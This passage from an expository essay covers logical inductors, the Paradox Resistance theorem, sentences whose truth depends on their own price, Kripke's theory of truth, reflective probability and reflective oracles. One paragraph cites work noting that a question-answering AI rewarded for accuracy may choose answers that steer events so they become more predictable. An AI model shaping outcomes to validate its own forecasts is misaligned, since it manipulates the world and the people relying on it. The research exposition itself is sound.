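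The map is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point however many sentences the trader orders. The theorem does not provide a way to reach it. Applying the map repeatedly from 0.79 gives 0.89, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. MarketMaker, the part of the algorithm that sets prices, instead tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's order for day n would gain at most 2^-n dollars in any world. The search always succeeds because the possible gain is close to zero near a fixed point. For the trader in the table, the limit on day 10 is about a tenth of a cent, and MarketMaker may choose any price from about 0.7995 to 0.8001. Over all days the trader gains less than $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

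MarketMaker checks the order's value both if the sentence is true and if it is false, so it doesn't need to work out which of the two its price will bring about. The guarantee therefore still holds when the price determines whether the sentence is true. The theorem of Vovk and colleagues about continuous bettors holds for the same reason.

No efficiently computable trader should be able to exploit the market, so the algorithm combines all such traders into one. It lists them and lets the kth one start trading on day k. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), so that all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and the combined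 trader would make unlimited gains because the other copies' losses are limited. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain at most $1 in total, so no trader in the list can exploit the market.

The market also learns through the budgets. Suppose the first trader on the list buys one share of the paradoxical sentence every day at any price, the thirtieth is the trader in the table, and nobody else trades in these sentences. The first trader's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and the thirtieth's have about a billionth, so the price soon rises close to $1. At that price the sentence is false, and the first trader loses nearly a dollar a day. The thirtieth trader's orders don't outweigh the first trader's until the first trader's copies with budgets up to about $30 have run out of money. The price then moves toward 0.8.

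### The Paradox Resistance theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor ends up with such prices. For any rational number p strictly between 0 and 1 and each day n, there is a sentence χ_n that is provably true exactly when P_n(χ_n) is below p. The price P_n(χ_n) tends to p as n grows, by the *Paradox Resistance theorem*.

The proof uses a general result about combinations of shares whose quantities vary continuously with the prices. If such a combination has the same value in every world consistent with the axioms, its market value tends to that value. Otherwise a trader could keep buying it below that value or selling it above.

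Suppose that p is 0.8 and that the price of χ_n is 0.75 on infinitely many days. Let w be 0 when the price is 0.8 or more, and let it rise linearly to 1 as the price falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 1/n. Consider w times the difference between $1 and a share of χ_n. This combination is worth nothing in any consistent world, because w is positive only when the price is below 0.8, and in that case χ_n is true and its share is worth $1. The combination's market value, w × (1 − P_n(χ_n)), must therefore tend to zero. But from day 20 onward, w is 1 whenever the price is 0.75, so the market value on those days is 25 cents, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other gap below 0.8. For prices that stay too high, the proof uses a quantity that is positive only above 0.8, where shares of χ_n are worthless.

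The ramp in w makes the argument legitimate, since a trader could not use a quantity that jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The ramp also becomes steeper every day, so for any gap, however small, traders can take full advantage of it from some day onward.

A companion result, the *Introspection theorem*, covers the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to statements about its own prices, such as "today's price of φ is between a and b". If the price is inside the range by more than a small margin, the inductor gives the statement a probability close to 1. If the price is outside by more than the margin, the probability is close to 0. Both the margin and the errors shrink to zero over time. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within the margin of an endpoint, and the price of the paradoxical sentence χ_n has to stay that close to its threshold of 0.8. If it were clearly below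 0.8, the inductor would give a probability close to 1 to the statement that it was below 0.8, and therefore to χ_n, so the price of χ_n would be close to $1.

This affects Caie's argument that an agent with good access to her own mind must break the probability axioms. He assumed that she can tell whether her credence is below the threshold, no matter how close to the threshold it is. A logical inductor has almost perfect access to its own beliefs, except at the threshold, and its prices tend toward satisfying the axioms. Its prices for χ_n and its negation tend to 0.8 and 0.2, whereas Caie's rule gave Alice credences of 0.5 and 1. Its prices for provably equivalent sentences also approach each other, whereas Caie's rule could require very different credences in them.

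### What a price of 80% means

χ_n involves no randomness. Its price on day n is either below 0.8 or not, and anyone who calculates the exact price knows whether the sentence is true. The 80% describes a pattern over many days and what traders can detect about that pattern.

If the price were exactly 0.8 every day, all the sentences would be false, and a trader who sold one share a day would make 80 cents each time. If it were always slightly below 0.8, all the sentences would be true, and a trader who bought one share a day would make about 20 cents each time. The continuity rule allows both traders because their orders are constant. The market is exploitable in both cases, even though the price tends to 0.8 as the Paradox Resistance theorem requires. A daily seller breaks even only if four sentences in five are true, so that one gain of 80 cents balances four losses of 20 cents. The price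 must therefore keep landing on both sides of 0.8, and on the low side about 80% of the time.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a high-precision brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become very confident that the claim is true, your probability is above 80% and the claim is false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability is below 80% and the claim is true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%, and you think it 80% likely that it will.

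The theorem guarantees only that the running frequency of true sentences has a *limit point* at 0.8, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often but may move away in between. If the frequency converges, it converges to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues show why they can't promise more in general with an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block share one truth value, which depends on whether a remote digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digits, 50% is the right price for every sentence. Yet the running frequency is at least 90% after any block of true sentences and at most 10% after any block of false ones. Another of their theorems implies that the frequency of true paradoxical sentences does converge to 0.8 on a fixed schedule of days spaced so widely that a trader can work out each result before the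 next sentence comes up.

The price also has no bias that a trader could express efficiently. A trader can select certain days, such as even-numbered days or days when some other sentence has a high price, as long as its selection varies continuously with prices. On the selected days, the average gap between price and truth again has a limit point at zero. So no trader can select days on which 90% of the paradoxical sentences are reliably true while the price stays near 0.8.

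A forecaster who always announced 0.79 would have a lower squared error than the logical inductor. Every sentence would be true, so the error would be 0.21², or about 0.04, each day. The logical inductor's prices are very close to 0.8 and make 80% of the sentences true, so their average error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, almost four times as large. The logical inductor can't keep its prices below the threshold because the daily buyer would exploit it.

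### The trader that continuity excludes

Suppose a trader buys one share of χ_n if its price is below 0.8 and sells one share otherwise. Like Alice's bookie, it wins every time, gaining more than 20 cents when it buys and at least 80 cents when it sells. To limit its risk to a dollar, it can wait for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading the next. This trader would exploit every market.

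The trader would also need very little computing power, since it only has to compare the market's price, a rational number, with 0.8. Only the continuity rule excludes it. The same rule keeps the market's calibration from looking terrible. Every sentence priced just below 0.8 is true, and every sentence priced at or just above 0.8 is false, so the market is well calibrated only if one groups together all the days on which its price is about 0.8.

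The limit on computing time also matters, because a trader that could calculate the price of χ_n before writing its order could order "buy one share" or "sell one share" as appropriate. Neither order has the price as an input, so both are continuous, and the trader would win every day. Calculating a logical inductor's prices must therefore take longer than its traders have, and in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm it takes vastly longer.

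They defend the continuity rule partly by arguing that a market can't have accurate beliefs about itself without something like it. With the trader that switches at 0.8, the price-adjustment map sends every price below 0.8 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point and no price clears the market. This is a good reason to restrict the traders somehow, because a standard that every market fails can't distinguish good beliefs from bad ones. The one-shot Dutch book test had the same problem in Alice's case. But this argument doesn't show that the continuous traders are the right ones to keep, or that a price is reasonable because those traders can't beat it.

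Their other defence is a more natural reading of the rule, in which traders have only "finite-precision access to the market prices", so that a small enough change in a price makes no difference to what a trader does. This slightly overstates what continuity requires, since the trader in the table responds to every change, however small. Continuity ensures only that small enough changes in price produce small changes in the order. It also sets no fixed limit on precision. A trader's ramp can become narrower every day, but MarketMaker has the trader's formula before it sets the price, and can always find a price on the ramp.

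The interpretation fits a bettor who has to measure someone's beliefs with an instrument better than it fits this market, whose prices are exact fractions that a program can read in full. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an alternative design that would build the imprecision in. Traders would not see the prices, but could draw random "true" or "false" answers for a sentence, with the probability of "true" equal to the price. Suppose a trader draws 10,000 answers, buys if fewer than 80% are "true" and sells otherwise. The share of "true" answers typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points between sets of draws, so the trader can't distinguish a price of 0.7999 from one of 0.8001. At either price it buys about half the time and sells the other half, and on average it gains almost nothing.

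The continuity rule also gives up little on other questions. Many of Garrabrant and colleagues' arguments begin with a trader that changes its behavior abruptly at a threshold, such as one that buys a share of a theorem whenever the price falls below 99 cents. They then make the change gradual, and the trader still makes unlimited profits from a market that keeps underpricing theorems. Continuous traders can therefore enforce most of what one would want from good beliefs about mathematics. But they can't exploit a sentence whose truth changes exactly where the price is, so for those sentences the continuity rule determines which price counts as reasonable. A price near 0.8 is reasonable if bettors can only measure it approximately, but someone who can read it exactly can exploit it.

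### Learning exactly what one will believe

The same difference in precision affects how far a logical inductor should trust its own future beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that a good reasoner should make exceptions to the seemingly reasonable principle that if you learn you will be at least 95% confident of something after thinking longer, you should be at least 95% confident now.

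Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on some later day is below 0.5. If you learn that the later price will be exactly 0.5, you can infer that the sentence is false, and a logical inductor gives it a very low probability on that condition. If you learn only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, you don't know which side it will be on, and the inductor gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. Knowing its future self's exact opinion is enough for the present reasoner to judge the sentence better than that future self does. Alice's colleague had the same advantage, and could be certain of her promotion after learning that her credence was 0.4.

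The self-trust theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors therefore replaces the condition "my later probability will be above p" with a weight, which is 0 if the later probability is p or less and rises linearly to 1 over a short interval above p. Suppose p is 0.49 and the interval is 0.005 wide. A later probability very close to 0.5 then gets full weight, and the theorem requires a present probability of at least about 0.49, which the inductor has. If p is 0.5, self-trust with the original condition would fail, because the sentence is false whenever its later probability is above 0.5. The weighted version holds because the later probability will exceed 0.5 by so little, if at all, that the weight is almost 0.

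### Long sequences and single sentences

The Paradox Resistance theorem concerns an infinite sequence of sentences, one for each day, and the price of each on its day. It doesn't imply that any particular sentence keeps a price of 0.8. After day 100, the sentence about the price on day 100 is an ordinary mathematical claim. Once the deductive process has calculated that price, it proves or refutes the sentence, and the sentence's price goes to 1 or 0.

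The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good price on day 100 itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. For instance, a logical inductor could give every sentence a price of zero on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2". Traders would make a lot of money that day, but their gains over time would still be limited, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

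The theorem also doesn't establish when the prices of paradoxical sentences come close to p. For ordinary theorems, Garrabrant and colleagues show that no general method can calculate how long prices take to approach $1. Suppose a computer could calculate, for every sentence and every price level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. One could then find out whether any given sentence was a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof, which exists if the sentence is a theorem. The second looks for a level that the price fails to stay above after the calculated day. Such a level exists if the sentence is not a theorem, because a logical inductor's price for it tends to something below $1. But no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

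If Alice's boss applied his rule to a new promotion every year forever, and she set her credences the way a logical inductor does for paradoxical sentences, her credences would approach 1/2 and she would get about half the promotions. For any single promotion, the logical induction criterion allows her any credence.

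## Several unexploitable prices for sentences that come true if believed

Suppose Alice's boss changes his rule and promotes her exactly when her credence that she will be promoted is at least 1/2. If she is certain that she will be promoted, she is, and if she is certain that she won't be, she isn't. The bookie can't take money from her in either case. For a logical inductor, the corresponding sentence σ_n is true exactly when its own price on day n is at least 0.5, and Gödel's diagonal lemma provides such a sentence for every n. Several prices for σ_n are unexploitable, whereas the price of a paradoxical sentence has to approach a single value.

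### Prices at the two ends

A trader that knows how σ_n works might order 10(x − 0.5) shares when the price is x, so it buys when the price is above 0.5 and sells when the price is below 0.5.

| Price | Order | Sentence | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sells 5 shares | false | 0 |
| 0.4 | sells 1 share | false | 40 cents |
| 0.5 | none | true | 0 |
| 0.6 | buys 1 share | true | 40 cents |
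| 1 | buys 5 shares | true | 0 |

This trader makes nothing at prices of 0, 0.5 and 1. A simpler trader that buys one share a day rules out a constant price of exactly 0.5, because every σ_n would then be true and each share would earn 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the *Provability Induction theorem*, which covers markets whose price stays on one side of the threshold. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then a logical inductor's price for each theorem on its day tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are all refutable, the price tends to 0. So if the price of σ_n is below 0.5 from some day onward, all the later sentences are refutable and the price tends to 0. If it is at least 0.5 from some day onward, the price tends to 1. A price that settles at 0.3 or 0.7 is exploitable.

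The order in which the algorithm lists its traders can decide whether the price ends up near $1 or near $0. Suppose the first trader on the list buys one share of σ_n every day at any price, the tenth sells one share every day at any price, and nobody else trades in these sentences. Suppose also that the deductive process settles each sentence before the next comes up. The first trader's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and the tenth's about a thousandth, so by day 10 MarketMaker has to set the price within half a cent of $1, which makes the sentence true. The first trader pays almost a dollar for a share worth a dollar, so it hardly gains or loses, and the price stays near $1. With a paradoxical sentence, the same trader lost nearly a dollar a day until its money ran out. If the two traders swap places on the list, the price goes to $0 and stays there.

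The order in which MarketMaker searches prices can also affect the result. If the trader in the table were the only one, MarketMaker would use the first price it tried that was close enough to 0, 0.5 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the list of traders or the search order.

### At the jump

The price could also stay very close to 0.5 and fall on both sides of it. If the traders' combined order at 0.5 is to buy, a price slightly below 0.5 makes the sentence false, and the order loses money. If the combined order is to sell, a price of exactly 0.5 makes the sentence true, and the order again loses money. Orders vary continuously with the price, so a small enough step below 0.5 doesn't turn a buy order into a sell order. Someone setting prices this way could therefore prevent any gain from σ_n. This argument covers one sentence on one day. A proof for a whole logical inductor would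 also have to handle related sentences and shares that the deductive process hasn't yet settled.

The published algorithm does not set prices with this aim, and its traders would tend to push the price away from the jump. Suppose one trader always buys one share and a second orders 100(0.5 − x) shares at price x, which pulls the price toward 0.5. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.51. This price makes σ_n true, so the first trader gains 49 cents and the second loses 49 cents. With a paradoxical sentence, the second trader would profit instead.

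In an online discussion, readers of the logical induction paper tried to define which prices remain possible when a response function f jumps. The first proposal called x "almost fixed" if, arbitrarily close to x, f takes values of at most x on the left and at least x on the right. By this definition, 0.5 is almost fixed for σ_n, whose response function is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. But the definition excludes 0.5 for the paradoxical sentence, whose response function is 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it, even though a logical inductor's price for that sentence tends to 0.5. A better definition from the discussion replaces f with continuous functions that approximate it more and more closely, and calls a point almost fixed if these functions always have fixed points that approach it. By this definition, 0.5 is almost fixed for both sentences.

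According to the discussion, the logical induction criterion does not determine which almost fixed point a logical inductor's prices end up near, and different logical inductors give different prices. Any one version of the algorithm gives definite prices that end up close to fixed points, but those prices depend on how it weights the programs that serve as traders.

### A smooth example

It follows from the criterion that a sentence with a smooth response function can also have several unexploitable prices. Let the digits of π from some remote position onward, read as a decimal fraction, serve as a random draw between 0 and 1. Suppose no trader can predict the draw in time, and let the sentence be true exactly when the draw is below f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, where x is the sentence's price that day. f(x) is the chance of getting at least two heads in three tosses of a coin that lands heads with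 probability x.

A buyer's average gain per share is f(x) − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), which is zero only at the three fixed points, 0, 0.5 and 1. At a price of 0.6, the sentence is true with probability 0.648, so a buyer gains 4.8 cents a share on average. At 0.4, the probability is 0.352, and a seller gains the same amount. These small gains are enough for exploitation. If the price stayed at 0.6 and each sentence was settled before the next, a trader that bought 0.1 shares for each dollar of its capital would never go into debt and would typically double its money about every 190 days.

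A theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about statistical patterns makes this precise. It allows the frequency with which sentences are true to depend on the market's prices, provided that traders can calculate this frequency from the prices and have no better way to predict the sentences. The price then approaches the frequency. Here the frequency is f(x), which a trader can calculate by multiplying and adding. The gap between x and f(x) therefore tends to zero, so the price approaches the set containing 0, 0.5 and 1. The theorem doesn't determine which of the three it approaches, or whether it keeps approaching the same one.

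### Unstable and alternating prices

The fixed point at 0.5 is *unstable* because f has a slope of 1.5 there, which enlarges small errors. If a forecaster starts at 0.51 and keeps announcing the probability that the last forecast produced, the forecasts move to 0.515, 0.522 and 0.534, and pass 0.99 at the twelfth step. Starting at 0.49 leads to 0 in the same way. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors almost disappear.

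The criterion still permits a price of 0.5, because it concerns profits and not what happens after the price is disturbed. At exactly 0.5, half the sentences are true and nobody gains on average. Traders could also keep the price close to 0.5. If one trader always buys one share and another orders 100n²(0.5 − x) shares at price x on day n, the price that day is 0.5 + 0.01/n². The second trader then loses less than a cent in total on average, although a run of bad luck could still use up its budget. If it used the same strategy on σ_n, it would lose almost 50 cents every day, however steeply its order depended on the price.

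A forecaster who learns from experience will avoid 0.5, though. Suppose the forecaster always announces the fraction of past sentences that were true. Mathematicians study such processes as urns, in which the share of red balls determines the chance that the next ball added is red. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) uses a theorem that if the response function is smooth, the fraction converges with probability 1 to a fixed point where the function's slope is at most 1. The only possible limits here are therefore 0 and 1. According to *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008), every stable fixed point has a positive chance of being the limit.

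Early luck therefore decides between them. If the record starts with one true and one false sentence, the next sentence has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the fraction of true sentences rises to 2/3 and the chance that the following sentence is true rises to 74%. When the response function is f(x) = x, as in James's jump over the chasm, every price is a fixed point. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes the urn for this case. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the share of red balls converges to a limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

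Prices may also alternate between fixed points forever. A market could price σ_n near 1 on even days and near 0 on odd days. The sentences for even days would then be true and the others false, so the price would be almost exactly right every day, and a trader who bet only on even days would have nothing to gain. A remote digit of π could even determine which of the two prices the market uses each day. Nobody could predict the next price, but it would still be right once it appeared. The price of a paradoxical sentence, by contrast, must converge.

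*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes how such a pattern might start and persist when two logical inductors repeatedly play Chicken. In this game, two drivers head toward each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. A rich trader in the first inductor pushes down the estimated value of swerving on even days, and a rich trader in the second does so on odd days. Each inductor learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because an inductor that tries going straight on the wrong day crashes and learns not to. This argument is plausible but unproven.

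### The truth-teller

The best-known sentence of this kind is the *truth-teller*, "This sentence is true", which doesn't mention a price. Whichever truth value we suppose it has, that value follows. Jiang (2025), in *Truth and Dependence*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, classifies sentences by counting such consistent suppositions. They are the fixed points of a function that takes a sentence's supposed truth value and returns the value that follows from it. The liar's function swaps true and false, so it has no fixed point, while the truth-teller's function has two. Jiang counts a sentence as true only if "true" is its function's only fixed point. Asking for the truth-teller's value is like asking for "the number x with x² = 4", when two numbers meet that condition.

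The philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth lets sentences be true, false or neither. A fixed point assigns one of these values to every sentence so that each sentence has the same value as the statement that it is true. As Walsh (2024) explains in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, in every fixed point the liar is neither true nor false. The truth-teller is true in some fixed points and false in others. It is neither in the *least* fixed point, which gives a sentence a truth value only if every fixed point gives it the same one.

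Unlike the truth-teller, σ_n is settled as true or false once the market sets its price on day n, because its truth depends only on whether that price is at least 0.5. The market faces the truth-teller's problem only when it chooses the price. The problem doesn't arise at all if a sentence refers to proof instead of price. In standard theories of arithmetic, a sentence that states its own provability is provable, as *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) recounts. By the Provability Induction theorem, the price of such sentences therefore converges to 1 in every logical inductor.

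### Rules for choosing

A rule for choosing among unexploitable prices might favor those that are stable, informative or beneficial, or it might leave the choice open. In the smooth example, replacing the sentence with its negation turns a price of x into 1 − x but leaves the response function 3x² − 2x³ unchanged. A rule that uses only the response function and treats a sentence and its negation alike therefore cannot select 1 over 0.

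Stability rules out 0.5 in this example only if we assume that forecasts change in a particular way. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a scenario in which people keep asking a prediction machine the same question, and the machine takes its previous answer into account, until its answers stop changing. This procedure leads away from 0.5. But a forecaster could also solve f(p) = p by bisection, a standard numerical method that repeatedly halves an interval containing a solution. Starting from the interval between 0.25 and 0.75, bisection finds 0.5 at the first step. Preferring stable prices makes sense if disturbances are likely and the forecaster responds to them in a particular way, but the betting standard includes neither assumption.

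Prices of 0 and 1 are also more informative than 0.5, because someone who reads them knows what will happen. As in James's case, the expected squared error is zero at 0 and 1 but not at 0.5. This is a reason to choose 0 or 1 only if it is good to make the world easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats this as a danger in AI systems that answer questions, because rewarding such a system for accuracy gives it an incentive to choose answers that make events more predictable.

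We can choose between prices of 0 and 1 by comparing their consequences. If the sentence is "the treatment works", and the treatment works better when people expect it to, a price of 1 is clearly preferable. A price of 0 is preferable for "the bank will fail". Choosing this way requires a ranking of outcomes. Bettors' profits don't provide one, and people with different interests may rank the outcomes differently.

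Without such a ranking, an unexploitable belief can do lasting harm. *What Would I Do?*, by Garrabrant, describes a program that goes left or right each day, whichever it predicts is more likely to win. Going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Yet a logical inductor can predict forever that going left would almost certainly lose. The program then never goes left, so it never gets evidence that would correct the prediction. Garrabrant's remedy keeps the same standard for beliefs but changes the program, so that it goes in a given direction whenever it is nearly certain that it won't. The program then learns that left is better and goes right only rarely.

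One could instead follow Kripke and withhold a value when the choice would be arbitrary. His *intrinsic* fixed points never conflict with any other fixed point about what is true. They can make "This sentence is either true or not true" true, but they give the truth-teller no value. A logical inductor has to price every sentence, so it could follow this rule only if the framework were changed. Even then, withholding a price from σ_n would make it false, because it is true only if its price is at least 0.5. Anyone who noticed this should give it a probability of 0. Suspending judgment had the same problem in Alice's case, where the result depended on the wording of the boss's rule.

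A middle value is no better as a way of staying neutral. Assigning 1/2 to σ_n is inconsistent, because that price makes the sentence true. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, which uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1, shows that assigning 1/2 to every sentence is consistent when the sentences only attribute truth or falsity to one another. Averaging the prices of two logical inductors can also fail. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example in which one inductor prices a sequence of sentences near 0.5, while the other prices the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0. The average is then about 0.75 for true sentences and 0.25 for false ones, so a trader who buys at 0.75 and sells at 0.25 gains about 25 cents each time.

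## Reflective oracles and the machine that defies its prediction

A logical inductor's forecasts about itself are consistent because traders would exploit it otherwise. Two other constructions produce similar forecasts without traders: a probability function that can describe its own values, and a hypothetical device that predicts programs that can consult it. Both require only that forecasts match what they predict, and both give up some exactness to make this possible.

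### A language that contains its own probabilities

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of all its true sentences and no others. Such a formula would let the language express the liar sentence. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a substitute in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that a language can still contain its own "subjective probability" function.

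The function, P, must be *coherent*, which means that it obeys the usual probability axioms. Ideally, it would also be exactly right about itself, so that if a sentence had probability 1, the statement that it did would also have probability 1. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) shows that adding this requirement to a basic set of axioms for self-applied probability leads to a contradiction. Let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is not 1, and suppose its probability is 1. Then "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. But that statement is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation both have probability 1, which is impossible. So λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ, so we have proved λ. One of the basic rules gives probability 1 to anything the axioms prove, so λ must also have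 probability 1, which is a contradiction.

Christiano and his co-authors avoid the contradiction with a weaker *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The intervals are open, meaning they exclude their endpoints. If P(φ) is 0.8, then P assigns probability 1 to the claim that the probability of φ is between 0.79 and 0.81, and also to the claim that it is between 0.7999 and 0.8001. The principle doesn't require P to assign probability 1 to the claim that the probability is exactly 0.8.

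Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when its own probability, P(G), is below 0.8. If P(G) were 0.7, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) is between 0.6 and 0.8", which implies G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.9, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) is above 0.8", which implies that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The only consistent value is 0.8. P then assigns probability 0.8 to "P(G) is below 0.8" and 0.2 to "P(G) is 0.8 or more", while assigning probability 1 to "P(G) is within a billionth of 0.8".

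A logical inductor's prices for such sentences also approach 0.8, but they keep landing above and below it. P(G) is a single number, exactly 0.8, so G is false if we read it as a statement about the actual function P. Someone who knew this and could sell a ticket on G for 80 cents would keep the 80 cents.

The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that assign a *set* of points to each point. The proof's rule assigns to each coherent function P the set of coherent functions that are certain of every interval statement true of P. The theorem requires each set to be *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. It then guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, and this P satisfies the reflection principle. The proof doesn't show how to compute this P.

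*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses a sentence like λ to show a drawback of the lost exactness. Under the reflection principle, P(λ) must be 1. If it were lower, P would assign probability 1 to the claim that P(λ) is below 1, and therefore to λ, which is a contradiction. But λ states that its probability is below 1, so P assigns probability 1 to a false statement about itself. P also assigns probability 1 to the claims that P(λ) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Together, these claims describe a number below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. Such numbers exist only in *nonstandard* models of arithmetic, which contain extra "whole numbers" larger than every familiar one (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). P therefore assigns probability zero to the claim that the whole numbers are just the familiar ones. The argument relies on adding up infinitely many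 probabilities, so a measure that only has to be additive over finitely many events can avoid the result.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects to a closely related defect. The probability that some whole number has a property should be the limit of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. P violates this condition badly. For example, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that there is a whole number n for which the probability of λ is below 1 − 1/n, but probability 0 to this for each particular n. Campbell-Moore's theory builds on Kripke's and satisfies a suitable version of the condition, but it gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, such as 0 to 1.

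According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a function like P must also assign probability zero to the claim that it both is coherent and satisfies a version of the reflection principle.

### Questions about programs that can ask questions

An *oracle*, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted one that would let programs predict each other. Simulation doesn't work in general, because if program A predicts program B by running it, and B predicts A the same way, neither ever finishes. A *halting oracle*, which reveals whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't generally predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

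The programs in their framework can toss coins with any rational bias and can call an oracle O. A *query* is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that outputs 0 or 1 and halts with probability 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query:

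- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

M can call the same oracle, so the oracle's answers about M may affect M's output probabilities. If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. The answers to separate calls are independent, even when a program repeats the same query.

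### Defying and copying the answer

Let M be a program that queries the oracle on (M, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the answer. M can refer to itself because a standard technique gives a program access to its own code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

Suppose x is below 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 1, which contradicts the supposition. If x is above 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. If x is exactly 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, including 1/2. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to this query with probability 1/2.

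If M queries the oracle on (M, 0.8) instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.2. M then outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the value that P assigns to G.

Now let C be a program that asks the oracle about (C, 0.5) and outputs the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, C also outputs 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so x is 1. Similarly, if x is below 1/2, x is 0. If x is exactly 1/2, neither condition applies, so 1/2 is also allowed. The probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent, and C's code doesn't determine which one holds.

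A program can find another program's probability to any precision by querying the oracle at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75, halving the remaining interval each time. But no program can always determine whether a probability is exactly 0.5. If one could, we could write a program that used this test to output 0 if its own probability was exactly 0.5, and otherwise did the opposite of what the oracle answered. No probability would be consistent with this program's behavior. Reflective oracles thus have the same limitation as P, which can locate its own values inside any open interval containing them but can't always identify them exactly.

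### Why the answers have to be random

If the oracle couldn't randomise, it would have to answer M's query with 0 or 1, and M would make either answer wrong. This is Dawid's jump function again. Letting the oracle randomise at 1/2 fills the gap in the function's graph with a vertical segment, which crosses the line where the answer matches x.

Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof does this for all programs at once. They consider every pair of lists in which the first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the second gives the probability that each program outputs 1. A rule assigns to each pair a set of permitted updated pairs. The updated probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p) is 1 if the second list gives M a probability above p, 0 if it gives M a probability below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it gives M exactly p. The rule updates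 M's probability by following M for one step. If M tosses a coin, its new probability is the weighted average of the probabilities for the two states that the coin can lead to. If M calls the oracle, the first list provides the weights.

Kakutani's theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, gives a pair that belongs to its own set, and the answers in this pair form a reflective oracle. The theorem requires the sets to be convex. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not, because it lacks the averages in between. A rule that allowed only definite answers would therefore fail this requirement, and the program M shows that no reflective oracle could satisfy such a rule.

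### Matching pennies and the choice of equilibrium

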